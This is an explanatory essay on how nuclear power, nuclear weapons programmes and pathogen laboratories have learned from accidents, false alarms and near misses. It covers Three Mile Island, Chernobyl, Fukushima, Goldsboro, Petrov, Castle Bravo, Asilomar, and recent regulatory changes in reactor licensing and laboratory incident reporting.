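Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, counted any accident that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in damage, which gave them more data than a narrower definition would have. They measured severity in dollars, valuing each death at $6 million. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl and then levelled off at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or slightly more than one a year worldwide.

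The typical accident also became cheaper after Three Mile Island, but the costs of the worst accidents followed a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events account for most of the total cost. In Wheatley and colleagues' 2015 preprint, the chance that an accident costs more than *x* million dollars is (*x*/20)^−0.55, so an accident ten times as expensive is only about 3.5 times less likely. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost almost five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined.

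An average based on such data means little, because the next disaster could change it greatly. Wheatley and colleagues found fairly strong evidence that small accidents became rarer. They also estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, but this forecast rests on very few events, and they could not measure the effect of safety improvements made since 2011. Costs are a poor guide to deaths, since much of the cost of Fukushima came from evacuation and cleaning up land.

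### Three accidents and their warnings

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core melted, but the containment building held in almost all the radioactivity, and researchers have found no clear effect on health.

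In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the problem in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that cutting back the water in such cases could lead to a meltdown and asked the company to send its customers new instructions. The company had not done so when the accident happened, thirteen months after the warning. Rasmussen's team had also identified small leaks and operator error as major risks.

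After the Three Mile Island accident, plants installed realistic control-room simulators and rewrote their emergency instructions. In December 1979, the power companies formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant, shares reports of faults and gives plants confidential ratings that affect their insurance premiums. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO's criticism helped force out the leaders of Philadelphia Electric after operators at its Peach Bottom plant had been sleeping on duty.

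Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but regulation and equipment also improved over the same period. Whatever the cause, the industry learned from the accident, as Wildavsky had argued it should be free to do.

At Chernobyl, operators were running a safety test with the reactor in an unstable condition. When its cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction sped up, whereas in most other reactors it would have slowed down. The control rods had graphite tips, so inserting them to shut down the reactor caused a brief increase in power at the bottom of the core. The reactor exploded, and it had no full containment building. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed the problem with the rods in 1983. The designers had promised changes but not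 made them, and the Chernobyl operators do not seem to have understood the danger.

The Soviet government kept the 1986 Chernobyl accident secret until a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout. Meanwhile, children nearby went on drinking contaminated milk. Among people exposed as children or teenagers, 19,233 thyroid cancers were later found, and the UN committee on radiation attributes about a quarter of them to radiation. Engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type, and in 1989 operators around the world formed an association modelled on the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

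The reactors at Fukushima shut down safely after an earthquake. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment, and three cores melted. The plant's defences were designed for waves of about 6 metres. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but commissioned further study instead of building a higher wall. According to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, evidence of waves above 10 metres in the area had been available since the 1980s. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and faced waves of about 13 metres, but it shut down safely because its builders had put it on higher ground.

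After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan created a more independent regulator. American plants bought portable pumps and generators that could keep a reactor cool if its main and backup power failed. The accident also showed that an evacuation can kill more people than the radiation. Some evacuation was probably necessary, but moving frail patients out of hospitals and care homes with little preparation was deadly.

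All three accidents had warnings that someone could have acted on. But their causes differed, and training operators better to handle stuck valves could not have protected Fukushima from a flood. Nuclear operators therefore need to learn from near misses and from risks that have not yet caused an accident anywhere.

### Whether severe accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will always have accidents, however well people run them. A complex system has parts that affect each other in ways its designers did not expect and its operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly, and there is little time or spare capacity to stop it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

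Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island, where several small faults combined and the instruments misled the operators. Extra safety devices can make this worse by adding parts that interact. He also thought that no way of organising the staff could fully solve the problem, because complexity requires the people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders without delay. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

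Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley instead studied organisations that seemed to avoid such accidents: American air traffic control, two aircraft carriers and a power company that ran a nuclear plant. La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) argued that these organisations cannot rely on trial and error, since a single error may be disastrous. They train constantly, have people check each other's work and reward staff for reporting mistakes. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop flight operations. The chain of command is strict in normal conditions, but when the pace rises, whoever knows most about a problem decides what to do. This partly answers Perrow's point about central orders.

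However, the Berkeley team chose organisations that already had good records, so their work cannot show how often the same practices fail elsewhere. Karen Marais, Nicolas Dulac and Nancy Leveson (2004) objected that these systems were less tightly coupled than Perrow's theory requires. Air traffic controllers keep planes well apart, for example, and an aircraft carrier can stop launching them. The 2025 collision near Washington showed that reliability can also decline.

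Perrow's theory is hard to test because it does not predict how often accidents will happen. Both a decade without a meltdown and a meltdown every year are consistent with it. It also explains Three Mile Island better than Fukushima, where the main failure, that the backup power equipment could flood, was easy to understand. The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons.

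### Whether strict rules cost lives

If nuclear power is much safer than coal, rules that prevent or delay new reactors could cause more deaths than they prevent. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, assuming that fossil fuels would otherwise have produced the same electricity.

Reactor closures provide more direct evidence. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two large nuclear plants because of safety concerns, and its coal plants replaced the lost power. Edson Severnini (2017) found that birth weight then fell by about 5% in the places where pollution rose most. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

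A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At the rates above, a rule that delays a reactor by one year causes about 200 deaths if coal supplies the electricity instead, 22 if gas does and almost none if wind or solar does. To offset 200 deaths, the rule would have to reduce the chance of an accident that kills 16,000 people by more than 1 percentage point over the reactor's lifetime. If the risk of a meltdown is one in 20,000 per year, the total risk over 60 years is 0.3%, so no rule could achieve this. If the risk is one in 1,450 per year, the total is about 4%, and a very effective rule might achieve it if most meltdowns killed that many people.

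Defenders of strict rules reply that the death rate was low partly because of those rules, so it might rise without them. Preventing accidents also keeps other reactors open. After Fukushima, Japan shut down its whole fleet and burned more imported fossil fuel, and Germany closed eight reactors within months. Safety rules were also not the only obstacle to nuclear power. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

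The case against a nuclear safety rule is strongest where coal would replace the lost nuclear power and the rule does little to prevent a severe accident. It is weaker in countries that would build wind, solar or gas plants instead.

### American regulation since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also required the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, the assumption behind the higher estimates of deaths from Chernobyl. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

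Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) describes a 553-page proposal for licensing reactors that the NRC issued in July 2026. In September, the NRC proposed another broad set of changes for both existing and new plants. The aim was to remove outdated requirements and rely more on estimates of risk, according to ISSSource's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

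In October the NRC issued a final rule that lets companies support their applications with evidence from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants must still meet the NRC's safety requirements and explain how their reactor differs from the demonstration reactor.

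In November the agency announced a rule that narrows the work of its independent safety committee to new designs and the most important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This could save time on familiar designs. But someone has to decide in advance which issues are important, and few people would have chosen a stuck valve before one contributed to the Three Mile Island accident.

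Developers predict very low risks for newer reactors. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites a manufacturer's estimate of one damaged core per 1.6 million reactor-years for the EPR, a large European design. At that rate, a fleet of 400 EPRs would average one damaged core every 4,000 years. Demonstration reactors can reveal faulty parts and design mistakes much sooner, but they cannot confirm a rate that low.

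## Nuclear weapons

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since then, and as far as anyone knows, no weapon has caused a nuclear explosion by accident.

Engineers have made American nuclear weapons safer by studying dozens of accidents in which a crew accidentally dropped a bomb or a bomb burned. They can examine the wreckage and find out how close the bomb came to exploding. Nuclear war, a different danger, could kill hundreds of millions of people. Nuclear powers have fought each other only in limited wars in which neither side used its nuclear weapons, so people have had to learn about this danger from false alarms and near misses.

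### Bombs that fell by accident

The first atomic bombs were hard to set off accidentally because crews kept the uranium or plutonium core apart from the explosives until shortly before use. In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the core built in. This made them ready to use at once but removed the simplest protection against an accident. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", according to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that a crash could also set off the ordinary explosives in a bomb and scatter its plutonium.

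On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). One bomb behaved almost as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. The breakup pulled out its safety pins, its parachute opened and its batteries started. Its arming switch, still set to "safe", kept it from exploding. The other bomb's parachute failed to open, so its high-voltage battery never started. The crash turned its arming switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts.

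Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, concluded that three of the four safety devices on the first Goldsboro bomb had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). The fourth worked as intended, so one could call Goldsboro a success for layered protection. However, the crash moved the same type of switch on the second bomb, and switches of this type had failed in other incidents.

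The accidents Strauss had predicted came a few years later. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, killing seven crew members. Explosives in some of its bombs went off and spread plutonium over the countryside, and the Navy took almost three months to recover another bomb from the Mediterranean. In January 1968 a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and its four bombs broke up. Both bombers had been on airborne alert, a programme that kept armed aircraft in the air around the clock in case a Soviet attack destroyed their bases. Senior defence officials had been trying to end these flights for several years, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), but succeeded only after Thule. By then Air Force aircraft had been involved in 25 nuclear weapon accidents since 1950, according to Air & Space Forces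 Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*.

### Locks and safer designs

Engineers at the weapons laboratories responded with several inventions:

- Permissive action links are coded locks that stop anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe.
- A second arming switch in the cockpit meant that two crew members had to agree before a bomber could release a live bomb.
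- A "strong link" keeps electricity from the detonators until it receives a specific signal, and it is built to survive a crash or fire. A "weak link" is a part the bomb needs in order to explode, and it is designed to fail early in a fire. The bomb should therefore stop working before the strong link gives way.
- Insensitive high explosives are much less likely to go off if someone drops or burns the bomb, which reduces the danger of another Palomares.

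The laboratories also adopted a numerical target after the crashes of the 1960s. According to the National Security Archive, the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was to be no more than one in a million for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons.

Meeting the target took much longer than setting it. In 1974 Sandia told the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed modification or retirement. According to an internal history by the Sandia engineer William Stevens, obtained by the National Security Archive (2022), the lab's staff brought weapon parts they had burned and crushed, and defence officials reacted angrily. The Defense Department accepted similar recommendations in principle in 1979. In 1990, after congressional hearings and Washington Post reports, it finally barred bombers on alert from carrying one type of missile with a suspect warhead. The military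 had reasons to delay besides embarrassment. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts that in the 1970s the Air Force preferred to spend its money on new weapons.

The learning cycle worked here, but it took about thirty years. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better engineering, because the United States also greatly reduced the opportunities for accidents when it stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert in 1968, took its bombers off ground alert in 1991 and dismantled most of its weapons. Procedures still fail occasionally. In August 2007, a crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because everyone who handled the missiles assumed someone else had checked them.

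Other countries have published much less about their accidents, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have made the same corrections.

### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. Someone had fed an exercise scenario into the live warning system. The Air Force then built a separate centre for tests and exercises.

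This did not prevent another false alarm seven months later, because the cause was different. NORAD continually tested its communication links by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip replaced some of the zeros with other digits, and bomber crews started their engines. Engineers then changed the test messages and added checks for errors.

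The most dangerous known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction rather than an attack. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. The Soviet military later reduced such errors by comparing the satellites' signals with those of a satellite in a different orbit.

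These corrections all dealt with faults that had already appeared. The officers on duty kept the false alarms from escalating by doubting the warnings and looking for other evidence. That takes time, and advances in weapons technology made mistakes harder to correct by reducing the time available. According to the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, the superpowers had many hours to check a warning when the threat came from bombers. Intercontinental missiles cut this to about thirty minutes in the 1960s, and submarines near the coast cut it to less than ten in the 1970s.

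Governments also tried to reduce misunderstandings between countries. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1988 to notify each other of missile launches. In January 1995, however, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

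### Sagan's test of two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used this history to compare Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems with the more optimistic view of researchers who studied high-reliability organisations. American nuclear forces were a demanding test for Perrow's theory because they had plenty of money, strict discipline and an obvious reason to avoid mistakes, so good management was as likely to prevent serious accidents there as anywhere.

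High-reliability researchers expected backups to make a system safer and organisations to learn from their errors. But Perrow's theory implied that backups could create new ways to fail, and Sagan added that people would hide mistakes to protect their careers and units.

Scott Sagan describes a backup at Thule, Greenland, that created a new danger. The Air Force worried that if the early-warning radar there stopped transmitting, nobody would know whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a cable had broken. It installed bomb detectors and also kept a B-52 circling overhead to watch the base. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs because it belonged to the airborne alert force. If it had crashed and a bomb had exploded, the detectors would have falsely confirmed a Soviet attack.

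Sagan found that little was learned from the mistakes made during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. He summarises several of them in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his published debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine test missiles at a base in California, then launched a tenth missile, without a warhead, in a scheduled test. Nobody seems to have considered how the Soviets might interpret the launch. In Montana, officers rewired their missiles so that they could launch them without outside authorisation, and someone altered the evidence before investigators could report it to higher command.

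On 28 October 1962, NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack. Officers realised the mistake only when there was no explosion in Tampa. The military left the relevant procedures unchanged, and seventeen years later NORAD again mistook an exercise for an attack.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's theory, but he did not blame incompetence. Political leaders had demanded that the weapons always be ready to fire within minutes and never go off by mistake, and each demand made the other harder to meet. In a passage reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that the military had managed these conflicting demands "with less success than we knew" but more than anyone should have expected.

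An optimist can argue that none of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion, as one would expect of a reliable organisation. Sagan answered that the outcome often depended on luck or on one person's good sense. Counting disasters cannot settle the dispute, because there have been none. Sagan's evidence on learning is stronger, since investigators can check whether a procedure changed after it failed, but it applies better to the military commands than to the weapons laboratories. In *On the Brink*, a review for *The American Scholar*, Sagan credited Sandia's engineers with persuading the Pentagon to adopt safer designs. The engineers may have found it easier to learn because they were examining hardware and would not be blamed for how the military had handled it.

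### Two predictions before a test

Edward Teller suggested at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942 that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. If a bomb heated the air enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and make more nitrogen fuse. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, calculated that this was extremely unlikely. The first test, in New Mexico in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere.

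Teller and two colleagues set out the argument that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere in a secret 1946 report. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in his blog, Restricted Data, that the report may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. A fusion reaction could spread through the air only if it added energy faster than the air lost it. Very hot air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, most of which escape through the surrounding air. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a rate close to the highest that seemed possible. Even at that rate, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered.

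The report's conclusion was less certain than this result suggests. The report mentioned a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere could burn in some way the physicists had not considered, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. In the 1950s, years after the first explosion, scientists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found it even less likely than assumed in the report (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

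The second prediction was the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. It produced 15 megatons, about 1,000 times as much as each of the bombs dropped on Japan.

About 40% of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-6, which turns into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when it absorbs a neutron. The rest was lithium-7, and the designers thought it would contribute little. They had overlooked what happens when a fast enough neutron hits it:

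⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The reaction produces tritium and a neutron. The extra tritium fused, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

The Castle Bravo explosion trapped scientists in their bunkers and affected ships outside the planners' danger zone, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Fallout reached several inhabited atolls within hours and exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation, according to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013). It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died later that year. Both the size of the explosion and the wind, which carried fallout towards the islands, contributed to the exposure.

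Some of the best physicists in the world made both predictions. To rule out a burning atmosphere, they needed only to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and they could exaggerate the gains to be safe. But predicting Bravo's power required them to include every important reaction, and they missed one that made the bomb far more dangerous than they expected. Theory is more trustworthy when it shows a wide margin of safety under pessimistic assumptions, though even then it can be wrong, since an overlooked reaction could also have spoiled the calculation about the atmosphere.

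Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Bravo as an example of a general problem. A calculation gives the chance of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance also includes the possibility of a mistake:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose scientists calculate that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that their argument is flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the calculated risk. Ord and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, but they estimate from retractions of medical papers that serious flaws are at least that common. A second, independent argument can reduce the risk of error.

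After the Castle Bravo test, physicists could find the reaction they had missed and correct their models, although fallout had already harmed the islanders. But if they had been wrong in calculating that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, nobody could have corrected the mistake afterward.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

A long peace is evidence that the yearly risk of nuclear war is not very high, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the yearly risk is a constant *p* and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war is (1 − *p*)^81.

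| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

By the usual 95% standard, the absence of nuclear war so far rules out only risks above about 3.7% a year. A yearly risk of 1% would produce such a record 44% of the time, yet it would make a nuclear war more likely than not over the next century. The record also does little to distinguish between high and low risks. It is only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%, so someone who initially thought the two equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about two to one.

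The assumption of a constant, independent risk is certainly wrong. The danger was much greater in October 1962 than in an ordinary month, and governments changed their behaviour afterwards. Until 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, so the first four years provide little evidence about the risk of war between nuclear powers. The past average could also be a poor estimate of the risk in a future with more nuclear states. Nor does the calculation correct for the fact that nobody would be alive to make it after a severe enough war.

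Near misses provide more information, but only if one can judge how close they came to nuclear war. Borrie reproduces a list of 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002, compiled by researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute. If each had a one in 20 chance of leading to nuclear war, all 13 would end peacefully about half the time, compared with only about 5% of the time if the chance were one in five. The record therefore suggests that the average risk per incident was below one in five, but it cannot show that every incident was harmless. The list may also omit secret incidents.

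### Deterrence or luck

Waltz attributed the long peace to nuclear deterrence. In his view, any leader can see that attacking a nuclear power risks the destruction of his own country, so even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter him. Waltz argued that the probability of a major war between nuclear states "approaches zero" and that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons should make the world safer.

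There is good evidence that fear of nuclear war made leaders cautious. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both looked for a way out of the Cuban crisis, and India and Pakistan kept their 1999 war in Kashmir limited. But Waltz's argument mainly concerns wars that leaders choose to start, and is less reassuring about a war that begins because a warning system fails or an officer acts without permission. Deterrence gives leaders a reason to prevent such failures, but, as Sagan pointed out, they still rely on large organisations with their own habits and interests to carry out their orders.

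Luck cannot be the whole explanation either, since people repeatedly chose to check a warning before acting on it, probably in part because they knew how disastrous a mistake could be. Deterrence and luck are compatible explanations. Deterrence may have made deliberate war very unlikely, while the need for a fast response kept the risk of accidental war higher than it had to be. Sagan compared the Cold War to walking across thin ice, and said that getting across once did not make it safe to try again.

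Newer nuclear powers may have less room for error, because rivals such as India and Pakistan share a border and would have only minutes to judge whether a warning was real. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

Sagan preferred small arsenals, with warheads stored away from the missiles and aircraft so that people would have time to discover a mistake. Defenders of high alert reply that this might tempt an enemy to strike before the other side could put its weapons together. Submarines weaken this objection for countries that have them, because an enemy would struggle to find and destroy them all.

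Nine countries have roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The United States and Russia own almost nine-tenths of them. Both still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, and China is expanding its arsenal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads under its counting rules and let each side inspect the other's bases, but inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in 2021, but no country that has them has joined it.

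## Research on dangerous microbes

A microbe that escapes from a laboratory, unlike an unexploded bomb that falls from an aircraft, can multiply and infect people who never went near the building. One bad escape could start a pandemic, so biologists have an unusually strong reason to make their work safe before the first disaster. Their best-known attempt to do so began in 1974.

### The Asilomar conference

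In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it inside bacteria. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into bacteria related to those that live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria infected people, and he put off the experiment. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. As far as anyone knows, all scientists complied with the request.

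About 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the meeting was held to review the science and discuss how to handle its possible dangers. The participants agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) required a version of this scheme for the research it funded.

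Because nobody had been hurt, the risk estimates were guesses, and researchers set out to test them. In one experiment, NIH scientists fed and injected mice with weakened bacteria carrying the complete DNA of a mouse virus, and none of the mice became infected. After such results and several years without a known illness, NIH relaxed the rules and by the early 1980s had exempted most experiments from them. This approach is close to the mix of cautious limits and deliberate tests that Morone and Woodhouse recommended.

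The feared accident never happened, but it may never have been likely. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it as a false alarm. Even if he was right, the alarm did little harm. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet, so the pause did not deprive patients of medicines or companies of products.

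The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting a watershed whose broader implications remain controversial. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The panel let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions, which suggests that the public could have been involved from the start without seriously harming the field.

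More seriously, the organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. A treaty banning them took effect a month after the conference. The Soviet Union had joined it but was secretly building an enormous weapons programme that used genetic engineering. Containment rules protect against careless scientists, but not against a government that wants to cause harm.

### Infections and escapes

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox in September 1978, almost a year after the world's last natural case. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a duct, but a court later acquitted the university of safety offences, and nobody has established how she caught it. Her mother also fell ill but recovered. After the outbreak, laboratories around the world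 destroyed their smallpox stocks or handed them over, and only two, in the United States and Russia, officially still keep the virus.

The virus that causes SARS, a dangerous lung disease, escaped from laboratories six times in 2003 and 2004, after the original epidemic had ended. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* counts one escape in Singapore, one in Taipei and four from a single laboratory in Beijing. The Singapore patient was a graduate student whose samples of a different virus had been contaminated with SARS. He infected none of his 84 contacts. Investigators found poor records, defective equipment and too little training at his laboratory. In Beijing, staff had handled virus that they wrongly believed was dead. One researcher there infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others.

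The largest outbreak that may have come from a laboratory was the influenza of 1977. It spread worldwide from China and the Soviet Union, mostly among people under about 25. Influenza normally changes every year, but this virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so someone had probably kept it in a freezer. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* lists it as a laboratory escape. Other researchers think the more likely source was a vaccine trial that used virus that was not properly weakened. Better laboratory containment would have prevented an escape, but not a release through a vaccine trial.

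Stuart Blacksell and colleagues (2024) searched journals and news reports from 2000 to 2021. They found that 309 people had been infected in laboratories with 51 pathogens, and that eight of these people had died. They also found 16 cases of pathogens escaping from laboratories. About half of the infections were with one type of *Salmonella*, which usually causes food poisoning. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports that procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3% of the incidents.

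The true numbers are certainly higher, because an escape can easily pass for an ordinary infection if the microbe causes a disease that is already common. The *Salmonella* study compared the genomes of a common laboratory strain with those of bacteria from elsewhere, and found close relatives of the strain in rivers and on vegetables in North America. The strain had evidently escaped several times.

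### Why there is no equivalent of aviation's reporting system

Unlike a plane crash, which an airline cannot hide, a laboratory accident may go unnoticed even by the laboratory itself. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* notes that the cause of an infection often remains unknown. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* found that every existing list of incidents is incomplete, partly because the original accounts are self-reported. Laboratories have no equivalent of flight recorders. The Chicago Convention obliges countries to investigate airliner accidents and publish the results, but no treaty requires this for microbes that escape from laboratories. Staff who report a mistake may also put their funding at risk.

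The amount of laboratory work is almost as hard to measure as the number of accidents. Laboratories work at four biosafety levels, with level 4 for the most dangerous microbes. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 38 laboratories at level 4 around 2010, but describes the number at level 3 as unknown and probably in the thousands. Nobody can therefore calculate a worldwide accident rate that accounts for how much work is done. American laboratories that handled listed pathogens filed 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person.

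Canada's reporting system is the closest to aviation's. Licensed laboratories must report exposures to a national office, which publishes an analysis every year. In the United States, reporting is split between agencies. NIH's rules, which grew out of the Asilomar conference, cover only genetic engineering at institutions it funds.

In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing these rules (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft would also cover natural microbes that cause human disease. Institutions would have to tell NIH about any incident at levels 3 and 4, including possible exposures, and about suspected infections at any level. They would use a standard form, which should make patterns easier to find. They would also have to post all their incident reports online, including reports of minor accidents that they need not send to NIH (NIH, 2026). Other laboratories could then learn from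 them, but public reports lack the confidentiality that encourages pilots to admit mistakes.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes between people. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped such work until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The American government paused its funding for similar experiments from 2014 to 2017.

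These experiments are gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe a new or stronger ability. Supporters hope it will help them predict how viruses evolve and prepare vaccines and treatments, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. If scientists know which changes make bird flu more contagious, they can look for those changes in wild birds. Critics answer that too few countries test birds thoroughly enough to use such warnings, and that companies can develop vaccines without making a worse virus. Neither side has shown how many lives the experiments would save.

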